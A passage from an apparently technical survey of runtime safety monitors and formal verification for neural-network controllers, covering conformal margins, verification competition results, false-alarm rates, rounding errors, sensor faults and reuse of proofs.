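The probability covers the calibration runs and the new run together. If engineers repeatedly recorded 99 calibration runs, computed a margin and drove once more, the margin would fail in at most 5 per cent of the repetitions. In practice they record one set and keep it, and with an unlucky set the margin will fail in more than 5 per cent of later runs. About one in 40 sets of 99 runs gives a margin that covers less than 90 per cent of new runs. With 5,680 calibration runs, the coverage is almost always within one percentage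 point of 95 per cent.

Engineers who want a guarantee for their particular set can use the largest of the 99 errors as the margin. By Wilks's result, this margin covers at least 95 per cent of new runs with 99.4 per cent confidence.

Even a perfectly calibrated margin guarantees coverage only on average over runs, not for the run in progress. Suppose one run in ten takes place in fog, and the margin always holds in clear weather but only half the time in fog. Overall coverage is then the nominal 95 per cent, but coverage for runs in fog is 50 per cent.

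The 5 per cent is also a share of all runs, including those in which the monitor returns "unknown". If the monitor returned "safe" in only one run in ten, half of those verdicts could be false without breaking the guarantee.

The guarantee covers only one check, at a fixed moment of each run. As with random sampling, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of checks. To cover a whole run, engineers can score each calibration run by its worst error over all checks. The resulting margin holds throughout a run with 95 per cent probability, but it is wider than the margin for a single check.

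### When the monitor changes the run

Marzari and colleagues point out in their survey that a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters. A fallback controller does too, so a monitor that intervenes can invalidate its own calibration. Suppose the engineers recorded all 99 runs with the policy driving throughout. In operation, the van brakes whenever the monitor returns "unknown", and other drivers react to the braking. The predictor must then forecast situations absent from the recordings, and its errors may be larger.

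Until the first intervention, the van drives as it would without a monitor, so a margin for whole runs still covers the predictions made up to then, but it guarantees nothing afterwards. Recording new calibration runs with the monitor switched on does not fully solve the problem, because a new margin makes the van brake at different moments, which changes the runs again. It is safer to freeze the monitor and its margin, then measure on new runs how often its "safe" verdicts are wrong.

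### Allowing for a known amount of change

Calibration runs often come from a simulator, which never matches the road exactly. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) widen the margin to allow for this in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, which extends the approach of *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023). They assume that the distance between the simulated and the real distribution is at most ε. One of their measures is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In that case, their formula simplifies to

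p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

The monitor therefore uses a failure level of δ − ε in the simulator, because the change in distribution can add at most ε on the road. For the van, ε = 2 per cent means using the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. If ε is 5 per cent or more, no number of simulated runs gives a finite margin.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the altitude of an F-16. They added random noise to one simulated flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They set ε to 14.2 per cent and aimed for 80 per cent coverage, which only the robust version achieved in 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration runs each. It used the 1,885th smallest error, whereas the ordinary formula gives the 1,601st. The paper also covers groups of drones, using a logic that can express spatial rules, such as that every drone must stay connected to one that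 meets some condition.

Choosing ε is difficult. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often don't know it exactly, and they treat it as a setting for making the monitor more cautious. Estimating ε to within a couple of percentage points generally takes hundreds of real runs, while 19 are enough for an ordinary margin at the 5 per cent level. The robust version is therefore most useful when real runs are very scarce and engineers have some other reason to believe the simulator is close to reality.

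Cairoli and colleagues describe another correction for cases where only the mix of situations changes. It gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. If fog is twice as common on the new route, foggy runs count double. To use this correction, engineers have to know how much more or less common each situation has become.

### Margins that adapt

An adaptive monitor updates its margin as it learns how its earlier predictions turned out. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule for this in 2021. The monitor starts with a failure level of δ and changes it after every check:

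new level = old level + γ(δ − e)

Here e is 1 if the margin failed and 0 if it held, and γ controls how fast the level changes. With δ = 5 per cent and γ = 0.01, a failure lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the margin, and a success raises it by 0.05 points. If the level falls to zero or below, the margin becomes infinite, so it can't fail.

This gives a guarantee that does not require exchangeability. The level can never fall below about −1 per cent, and each failure lowers it by as much as 19 successes raise it. Adding up these changes shows that there are at most 0.05T + 6 failures in T checks, however the environment behaves.

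The guarantee limits the average failure rate over a long period, but failures can still cluster. After about 1,900 checks without a failure, or just over three minutes at ten checks a second, the level could rise from 5 to 100 per cent and leave almost no margin. If the road then became slippery, the margin could fail about 100 times in a row, over about ten seconds, before it became infinite.

The rule also needs the outcome of each prediction. For the van, that outcome arrives 5 seconds later, so dozens of further predictions may fail before the rule adjusts the margin. If the fallback controller takes over in the meantime, the prediction for the policy can't be checked.

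### Imitating a slow verifier

Sometimes engineers have a model, but verification with it takes too long to finish within the control interval. *Neural predictive monitoring*, the subject of the tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues, trains a network to imitate the verifier. Before deployment, the verifier labels a large sample of states as safe or unsafe, counting inconclusive results as unsafe, and the network learns to predict these labels. During operation, a single pass through the network replaces the verification.

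Conformal prediction then determines which labels are plausible for a new state. Suppose the network gives "unsafe" a likelihood of only 2 per cent. Of 99 calibration states that the verifier labelled unsafe, only three received an even lower likelihood. A truly unsafe state would receive a value this low at most 4 times in 100, so at a 5 per cent level the monitor discards "unsafe". If "safe" is then the only label left, it becomes the verdict. If both labels remain, or neither does, the prediction is unreliable and the monitor should treat the state as unknown.

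The example compares the new state only with unsafe ones, which matters when violations are rare. If 1 per cent of states are unsafe, a monitor that always returns "safe" is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every violation. Calibrating each label separately limits the share of unsafe states for which the monitor wrongly discards "unsafe".

Cairoli and colleagues also train a second program to flag likely mistakes, based on how plausible each label is, and the monitor rejects the flagged verdicts. Engineers can have the slow verifier label more states like the rejected ones and retrain the network on them. Because the rejection program is learned, the conformal guarantee does not limit the error rate among the accepted verdicts.

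*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) extends the approach to noisy sensors by using a sequence of past readings as the input. According to the tutorial, this version is limited to deterministic systems, and the guarantee does not strictly apply to the stream of data that a working monitor receives, because readings from a continuous run are not exchangeable. Even where the guarantee holds, it concerns agreement with the slow verifier, so any error in the verifier's model carries over to the network.

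### Random policies and learned dynamics

Some reinforcement learning policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that the network computes. If a policy gives "forward" a probability of 1 per cent, a robot that makes ten decisions a second will drive forward about once every ten seconds, even if "left" always has the highest score. Calibrated prediction can handle such policies without change, because the recorded runs already include the random choices. Verifiers that bound a network's output usually assume that the policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

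In the 2023 workshop paper *RAVE*, Guo, Lee and colleagues add two approximation strategies to existing verifiers to handle random policies and unknown state transitions. They report a proof that their technique guarantees safety at run time, and say it preserved the agent's performance in experiments on three tasks. The value of the guarantee depends on the theorem's assumptions, which the abstract does not state. Observations alone can't rule out a transition that has never occurred, so a guarantee for unknown transitions has to assume some limit on them or allow some probability of failure.

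Ma and colleagues take the second approach, for deterministic policies in random environments. They train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use conformal prediction to put a margin around each prediction. A reachability program then follows sets of states through the policy and the learned network, as it would with known equations, and widens each set by the margin. As long as the margins hold, the sets contain the true states. The method does not require the environment to change smoothly from one state to the next, and the same learned model works for any number of steps.

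Training adjusts the policy and the learned model together to earn high rewards and to extend the period for which the proof succeeds. Ma and colleagues tested the method in seven settings that involved balancing a pole, following a lane, flying a drone and navigating. They report that it gave stronger safety guarantees than the methods they compared it with and earned high average rewards.

The guarantee concerns a run from a randomly drawn starting state, so it is mainly a statement about the policy before deployment. A runtime monitor could start the sets from the current state instead, but its calibration data would have to come from states like those that occur during operation. Retraining the policy also requires new calibration runs, because a different policy visits different states, where the learned model may be less accurate.

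## How much accuracy is lost in exchange for speed?

A map can leave out 10 per cent of a region, a bound can be 20 per cent too wide, and a calibrated prediction can fail in 5 per cent of runs. These figures describe different kinds of error, so they can't rank the three methods. Five measures make a comparison possible:

- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe decisions for which the monitor does not return "safe".
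- The *miss rate* is the share of violations for which it does return "safe".
- The *unknown share* is the share of all checks that end in "unknown".
- The *recovered share* is the share of the true region, by volume, that a map contains.
- The *worst-case time* is the longest that any check takes.

The fallback controller takes over after "unknown" just as it does after "unsafe", so an "unknown" counts as a false alarm if the decision was safe and does not count as a miss if the decision was a violation.

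| Method | False alarms | Misses | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed bounds | yes | no | many splits |
| Random sampling of one decision | no | yes | many samples |
| Map with proofs (PREMAP) | yes | no | a long list of regions |
| Map from samples (ε-ProVe, RF-ProVe) | yes | yes | a long list of regions |
| Look-ahead with a motion model | yes | only if the model is wrong | long horizons, many splits |
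| Local certificate check | yes | only if the model is wrong | a complicated boundary nearby |
| Calibrated prediction | yes | yes | a large predictor |

The entries assume that the sensor errors stay within their stated limits and that the software has no bugs.

The average miss rate of random sampling depends on how large the violating regions are in practice, which engineers usually don't know, so a single figure would be misleading. With 1,379 samples, a monitor misses a violation that fills 1 per cent of the box about once in a million checks, but it missed the tiny triangle in the small example network 86 times in 100.

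### Maps of whole regions

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues compare three approximate methods on four tasks and include an exact method on the smallest task. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance task in which the aircraft can only climb or descend. "Error" is the share of the mapped volume that is wrongly included.

| Task | Method | Recovered share | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
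| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
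| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, PREMAP is roughly 500 times as fast as the exact method, in exchange for giving up about 9 per cent of the region. RF-ProVe also accepts a small error and is 43 times as fast as PREMAP. But ε-ProVe took less than half as long as RF-ProVe on CartPole and about a fifth as long on LunarLander.

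On the first three tasks, all the approximate methods recovered nearly the same share, slightly more than 90 or 75 per cent. They probably stopped at a preset target, so these figures don't show how much each could recover with more time.

All of these times are longer than a control interval of 100 milliseconds. If engineers build the map before deployment, the delay is acceptable because the monitor only has to search the map during operation. If the property changes during operation, the map has to be rebuilt. RF-ProVe could rebuild the VCAS map about three times a second, while PREMAP's map would be 13 seconds out of date when finished.

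Gaps in a map of certified regions cause only false alarms, but wrongly included volume causes misses. The reverse is true for a map of unsafe regions.

### Single decisions in the 2026 competition

The main track of the 2026 neural network verification competition had 3,373 queries, on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, and gave one incorrect result. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and no incorrect results.

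Of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN did not settle correctly, 77 involved two small vision transformers and nearly all the others involved image classifiers. It settled every query in the control benchmarks ACAS Xu, cersyve and LSNC. The number of parameters did not reliably predict difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million parameters, but PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none of the 68 true properties in LSNC, whose network has 275 parameters.

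Even fast proofs took much longer than a control interval. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 ACAS Xu queries, all of which hold. These times exclude start-up. Proofs over a small box of sensor noise should take less time.

The minimal entry SuperSimple shows how many proofs a monitor loses if it computes bounds but never splits the box. The table counts only properties that hold, so a monitor would raise a false alarm each time it failed to prove one.

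| Benchmark | Properties that hold | Proved without splitting (SuperSimple) | Proved with splitting (α,β-CROWN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifier | 121 | 120 | 121 |
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 54 | 139 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 59 | 14 | 59 |
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

On ACAS Xu, the false-alarm rate without splitting is 61 per cent. A monitor with small noise boxes should have a much lower rate, but these results do not measure it.

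SobolBox makes the opposite kind of error, because it can return "safe" without a proof. It runs the network on widely spread inputs, then searches near the most promising ones for more extreme outputs. Two of its 206 "safe" verdicts were wrong. Both were almost certainly on an image generator for which other tools found 12 violations and SobolBox found 10, a miss rate of one in six. SobolBox was also slow, taking about 66 seconds on most of the ACAS Xu queries that PyRAT proved in under 3.

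It is sometimes unclear whether a verdict is a miss. In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported violations of 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property received both verdicts, yet none of the three tools lost points. A rule about rounding probably explains this. A counterexample that breaks the property only when the judges allow an output error of 0.0001 earns full points but does not refute another tool's proof.

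### Several steps in the closed-loop competition

A separate competition tests predictions of how a controller and its surroundings behave together. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 simulated systems. The controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table shows how long each tool took to prove the property for some of these systems.

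| System | Control interval | Intervals predicted | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance (VerticalCAS) | 1 s | 10 | 0.22 s | 0.28 s | 0.02 s |
| Cart with rotating weight | 0.5 s | 10 | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.15 s |
| Car following another | 0.1 s | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.49 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 0.2 s | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
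| Robot navigation, robust training | 0.2 s | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 0.1 s | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum | 0.05 s | 20 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 1 s | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart and pole | 0.02 s | 500 | smaller set only | unknown | no result |

Only JuliaReach's run on VerticalCAS would finish within 100 milliseconds. If the limit is instead each system's own control interval, all three tools were fast enough for VerticalCAS, and JuliaReach was also fast enough for the cart with the rotating weight.

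A runtime monitor would have an easier task than the car-following test, in which JuliaReach predicted 50 control intervals in 0.49 seconds, or about 10 milliseconds per interval. At that rate, a monitor could predict half a second ahead in about 50 milliseconds. The test's starting set also let the position of the car in front vary by 20 metres. A monitor would have a much more precise estimate of this position.

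The fourth tool, immrax, was the fastest on several systems, but it solved a different problem. It assumes that the controller updates its action continuously instead of holding it for a control interval. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved the property, while immrax took 0.03 seconds to find a violation that occurs only with continuous updates, so its result doesn't apply to the original system.

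Training made a larger difference than most improvements to the tools. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but training one of them on whole sets of possible states cut CORA's time from 412 to 2.3 seconds. The largest speed-up reported for JuliaReach since 2025 was from 232 to 66 seconds, on another version of the cart with the rotating weight. The set of problems the tools could solve hardly changed.

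### From error rates to alarms per hour

A robot that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the monitor would call the fallback controller needlessly

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 times an hour

Limiting needless interventions to one per eight-hour shift would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 288,000. There may be fewer interventions than alarms, because successive readings are similar and a single awkward corner can cause a dozen alarms in a row. But those alarms may keep the robot stuck in the corner.

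Measurements on a wheeled robot suggest that 0.1 per cent is a demanding target. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs with seven training methods and checked every state afterwards. They computed guaranteed bounds on the robot's speed and turning rate under sensor error, then tested nine combinations within those bounds for collisions. In simulated runs that reached the goal, between 0.4 and 3.5 per cent of states failed the check, depending on the method. At ten checks a second, that would be 144 to 1,260 alarms an hour. On a real robot, 0.1 per cent of states failed in the best policy's successful runs, which would be 36 alarms an hour.

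Some of these alarms may have been justified even though the run ended well, because a slightly different sensor error in the same state might have caused a collision. The nine combinations can also miss a dangerous action that lies between them, so this check can both raise false alarms and miss real dangers, even though the bounds are sound.

### When real violations are rare

The rarer violations are, the smaller the share of alarms that are genuine. Let p be the share of checks in which the policy really violates the property, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

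p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + f(1 − p))

The table uses a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and assumes that the monitor misses nothing.

| Real violations | Genuine alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 checks | 360 | 36 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 36 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.36 | 36 | 1% |

Improving the policy therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, even though the monitor hasn't changed. A person who has to respond to 99 false alarms for every real one has a strong reason to start ignoring the monitor. An automatic fallback controller would respond to every alarm, but it may brake so often that the robot is no longer useful.

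A slower second check can restore much of the alarms' credibility. If it clears 99 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the share of alarms in the last row that are real rises from 1 to 50 per cent. The robot could begin braking at the first alarm and resume driving if the second check proves the alarm false.

Accepting some misses to reduce false alarms may be reasonable, depending on how much harm a miss could do. If a monitor runs 10 checks per second and 1 in 100,000 checks involves a violation, a monitor with a miss rate of 1 per cent will miss a violation about every 278 hours. That might be tolerable for a slow indoor robot, but not for an aircraft.

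### Why accuracy falls with inputs, box size and horizon

Adding inputs widens the gap between the worst case and what usually happens. Suppose a decision depends on the summed errors of 30 lidar beams, each off by up to 2 centimetres. A sound check has to allow for a total error of 60 centimetres. If the errors are independent and uniform, their sum has a standard deviation of 6.3 centimetres, and the largest total among 1,379 random samples is typically about 20 centimetres. Sound checks therefore raise alarms about combinations that almost never occur, and random sampling leaves most of the possible range untested.

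Extra inputs also make some calculations much larger. A degree-3 polynomial, which a Taylor model might use, has up to 20 terms with three inputs and up to 3,654 with 26 inputs. He and colleagues gave their policies hidden layers of only 26 units so that POLAR, a program that uses Taylor models, could bound them. Checking one state still took an average of 2.5 seconds with ten processor threads, which is 25 times as long as a 100-millisecond control interval.

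Splitting a box tightens the bounds and enlarging it loosens them, because in a larger box more ReLUs can switch between on and off, and the lines around them fit less well. If a unit's input ranges from −w to w, the upper line is w/2 too high at zero, so doubling the range doubles this error. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's property only when the starting range of each of the six uncertain variables was cut to a hundredth of its width. For the cart and pole, CORA needed a starting set 40 per cent as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the volume.

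Over a long horizon, errors compound from one control interval to the next. If each step made the predicted set 1 per cent too wide, the set would be 1.6 times its correct width after 50 steps and 145 times after 500. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is why the cart and pole is so difficult. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second prediction takes 500 steps.

Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces can recover the lost accuracy, but it takes time. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour to prove the quadrotor's property because it split the set into 1,024 pieces.

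### Which benchmarks are missing

Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for checking reinforcement learning policies over several steps. The closed-loop competition partly fills this gap, but its organisers want larger networks, more realistic motion and harder properties. They also want a standard file format to make it easier to enter new tools.

Neither competition tests monitors under run-time conditions. In the main track of the neural network competition, the shortest average time limit of any benchmark is 20 seconds per query, 200 times a control interval of 100 milliseconds. The closed-loop competition starts each system from one fixed set, whereas a monitor has to check a new set at every reading. A suitable benchmark would supply recorded sensor readings in order, stop each check at a deadline and run on hardware that a robot can carry. It would report false alarms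 per hour, missed detections and the longest time a check took.

It would also need enough known violations to measure how often a verifier misses one. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the competition's vision transformer benchmark lacks them because its designers removed nearly all the cases in which an attack had found a counterexample. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties, while a tool called ACT earned full marks by declaring all 200 safe, as would any program that answered "safe" to every query.

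## Under what conditions does a "safe" verdict hold on the real system?

A sound check can return "safe" just before a collision because its proof applies to a mathematical description of the robot. The real robot may differ from that description in its arithmetic, sensors, motion, weights or memory. The rule being checked may also be wrong.

### Rounding errors

Most networks run in float32, a number format that keeps about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of every calculation. Near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If a network adds a million to the scores 0.53 and 0.51 and later subtracts it, both come out as 0.5, so the first score is no longer higher.

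A Lipschitz certificate overestimates how much the output can change, but this margin does not always cover such errors. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that calculates exactly. For each of three image classifiers, he searched near the border between two classes for certified inputs with a close neighbour in another class. He found false certificates for all three, but only at distances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard distances, such as 0.3 for MNIST, he found none among the test images.

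An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and made the output layer subtract it again. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel and the Lipschitz constants stay the same, but in float32 the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and for 24 of these Murray found a permitted change to the image that altered the network's answer. Similar changes to two other networks led to 204 and 370 false certificates. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent.

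Murray's repair adds a term to the certificate's condition:

m_j(x) > L_j · ε + E_j

E_j is an upper bound on how much rounding can change the lead over rival j, at x and at every input within ε. The repaired certifier also checks that no intermediate result is too large for the number format. It rejected all the false certificates Murray had found. The table shows the share of test inputs it certifies on four ordinary networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network at higher precision to measure part of the rounding error.

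| Network | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Measuring the errors raises the time per input from 2–8 to 5–16 milliseconds on a laptop. In float64, which keeps about 16 digits, allowing for rounding did not reduce the number of certificates, but a policy needs more memory and computing time in this format. In float16, which keeps only about three digits, the certifier issued no certificates.

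According to Murray, many other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and CORA, assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Engineers can look for rounding errors by running recorded inputs through the network in float64 and comparing the scores with those from the robot's computer. They need to use the robot's own hardware and software, because the order in which a processor adds numbers affects the rounding. Murray cites Szász and colleagues, who built networks with a hidden fault that a difference in rounding can trigger.

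Tiny errors can also undermine a proof about motion. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025), a robot at distance p from an obstacle may choose any forward speed v with Tv ≤ p, where T is the control interval. With exact numbers, it never collides. But when p reaches zero, the only permitted speed is zero, and any forward error causes a collision. The robot has to be able to reverse, because small forward errors can add up even if it brakes earlier. If its speed can be wrong by up to δ, it must choose v so that p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, which means backing away slightly when it is very close.

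Teuber and colleagues test a rule as a game in which one player picks a permitted action and the other picks the worst error within the limits. The rule is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. A published rule for adaptive cruise control came with a proof of safety but failed this test, because it let the car get so close to the one in front that only exact full braking would prevent a crash. Teuber and colleagues corrected the rule and proved that a network obeys it despite errors. The proof took 9.3 minutes instead of 2.0.

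Such a proof can also reduce the hardware needed. For the simple robot, the proof held for speed errors of up to 0.25, so the calculation could use numbers of at most 17 bits instead of 32, and it took 30 clock cycles instead of 68.

### Sensor errors outside the box

The proof covers the robot's true state only if that state lies in the box the monitor checked. Engineers usually set the size of the box from the sensor's data sheet or by comparing readings with known distances. They have to consider the errors in all the inputs together. If the box allows each of 30 lidar beams an error of 2 centimetres, each beam exceeds that limit in one reading in 1,000, and the errors are independent, then about 3 per cent of readings have at least one beam outside the limit. At ten readings a second, the guarantee would not cover about 1,060 readings an hour.

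A larger box covers more of these errors but makes the bounds looser. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, study controllers that act on an estimate of the state, such as a taxiing aircraft that judges its position from camera images. They treat the estimate as the true state plus an error of limited size. At each true state, they bound the actions that such an error could cause, then assume the worst one at every moment. They point out that the limit can always be set large enough to cover the errors that occur in operation, but that this makes the analysis more conservative. Similarly, a valid barrier function may not exist if the permitted error is too large.

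Some sensor errors are too large for any useful box to cover. A lidar beam may pass through a glass door 40 centimetres away and measure the distance to a wall 4 metres away. The monitor then checks a box around 4 metres and returns "safe", and the robot hits the glass. An ultrasonic sensor would detect the door, so a large difference between the two readings could trigger the fallback controller in time. This requires a second sensor, and the robot will also brake when that sensor is wrong.

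Even if every measured distance is correct, the robot can still be in danger when something blocks the sensor's view. A person behind a corner, for example, does not appear in the readings. A look-ahead check has to allow for someone stepping out of any hidden area, so the robot must be able to stop before it reaches the corner. If it brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, it can be moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is 25 centimetres from the corner. It therefore has to slow down at every doorway, even though usually nobody is there.

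An attacker can choose the sensor error. If they can falsify any two of the 30 beams, the monitor has to check every possible pair, allowing both beams in the pair to take any value. That requires checking 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 boxes for one decision. With three falsified beams, the number rises to 4,060. If an obstacle is visible to only two beams, the attacker can hide it, and the robot needs another sensor to detect it.

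### Motion that does not match the model

Look-ahead checks and barrier functions also depend on a model of the robot's motion and on a limit on disturbances such as wind or wheel slip. The real robot Jäger and colleagues tested strayed several metres from its path because it didn't move exactly as their equations predicted.

A monitor can detect a mismatch between the real system and its model by comparing the observed motion with the model. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, automatically derives this test from the model as a formula about the states before and after a step. The formula holds only if the model permits that step. One version tests the controller's choice of action, and another tests whether the robot and its surroundings then moved as the model allows. Teuber and colleagues prove before deployment that the network satisfies the first version's formula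 in every relevant state, so the monitor doesn't have to check it at run time.

Suppose the robot drives towards a wall at 0.4 metres per second. The model allows for an error of up to 0.02 metres per second in this speed, and each distance reading can be off by up to 1 centimetre. After half a second, the robot should be 20 centimetres closer. The speed error can change this distance by up to 1 centimetre, and the errors in the two readings can change it by up to 2, so the monitor accepts any decrease of 17 to 23 centimetres. If the readings fall from 100 to 74 centimetres, the model is wrong or a sensor has failed, and the fallback controller takes over.

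Sensor noise can hide smaller mismatches. At a true speed of 0.45 metres per second, the speed error is more than twice the permitted one, but the robot covers only 22.5 centimetres in half a second, which the monitor may accept. Over 2 seconds it covers 90 centimetres, while the model allows at most 84. Sensor errors could reduce the measured change to 88 centimetres, but that still exceeds the monitor's limit of 86, which already allows for those errors. The monitor can therefore detect the mismatch by comparing readings over a longer period, but the warning comes later.

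The monitor also tests only the parts of the model that the robot is using. If a wet floor reduces braking from 0.5 to 0.3 metres per second squared, a robot driving at 0.4 metres per second needs 27 centimetres to stop instead of 16. The monitor can't detect this until the robot brakes, when it may be too late. A short braking test at the start of each shift would help, but the floor may be drier where the robot takes the test. The fallback controller has the same problem if its proof uses the same model. Engineers can base that proof on the worst floor they expect, but the monitor will then intervene earlier everywhere.

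### A network that has changed

A proof covers only one set of weights. Engineers often *quantise* a finished network, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. They may also *prune* it by removing weights, or *fine-tune* it with further training. Even a small change can break a property. The policy that approaches a wall at the speed v = ReLU(0.8d − 0.4) stops half a metre away. If engineers round its weights to the nearest sixteenth, 0.8 becomes 0.8125 and 0.4 becomes 0.375. The robot then stops 46 centimetres from the wall, which breaks the half-metre rule.

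If the network isn't supposed to change, a checksum of the weights is enough to detect that the wrong file was loaded. For permitted changes, *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to prove cryptographically, without revealing the weights, that a deployed model differs from a trusted one only in an approved way, such as by a limited amount. This proof is evidence of safety only if the safety property holds for every approved change.

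Engineers can also compare the two networks directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* bounds the difference between a network and its pruned, retrained version. If "left" leads "forward" by at least 0.3 throughout the box and the change alters this lead by at most 0.1, the property still holds.

### Reusing an earlier proof

If the comparison fails, the changed network needs a new proof, but reusing parts of the old proof can make the new one faster to compute. In *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021), the verifier starts with the pieces it split the input set into last time and recomputes only what has changed.

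In the paper's example, the network has a single input between −5 and 3, and its output must stay between −2 and 12. With that range split at −1, the verifier proves that the lower piece gives outputs from 2 to 10 and the upper piece gives outputs from 0 to 5. Extending the input range down to −6 changes only the lower piece. The network's Lipschitz constant is 2 and the new edge is 1 away from the old one, so the lower piece's output bounds widen by 2 on each side, to between 0 and 12. The property still holds, and the verifier didn't have to bound the network again.

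Wei and Liu handle changing weights by verifying an *interval network*, in which each weight is a range instead of a single number. If the range for a weight of 2 is 1.9 to 2.1, the proof also covers an update that changes the weight to 2.1. Wider ranges cover more updates but loosen the bounds. While one proof is in use, a second processor can prepare the next.

These methods were tested on a network that predicts human movement, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The table compares average computing times and the share of the input set for which the verifier found a proof.

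| What changes | Time from scratch | Time with reuse | Share proved from scratch | Share proved with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input set | 11.2 s | 0.95 s | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| All weights | 11.6 s | 0.43 s | 93.7% | 93.1% |
| Last layer only | 11.4 s | 0.12 s | 94.4% | 93.7% |

The fastest repeat check is 94 times as fast as starting again, but it still takes slightly longer than a control interval of 0.1 seconds. When the weights changed, about 6 per cent of the input set remained unproved with either method, so a monitor would have to return "unknown" for the whole set. A robot that learns while it operates can keep using its old weights until the proof for the new ones is finished, but it can't postpone a check this way when its surroundings change.

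Later methods give smaller speed-ups on other problems. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) describes a method that stores a box of values at a hidden layer from which the rest of the network always satisfies the property, then adjusts the box for the changed network. The verifier then has to bound each input set only up to that layer, and the proof is complete if the result lies inside the box. For quantised networks, verification was typically 1.55 times as fast as before and at most 4.1 times as fast. For pruned networks, it was typically 1.48 times as fast and at most 2.8 times as fast.

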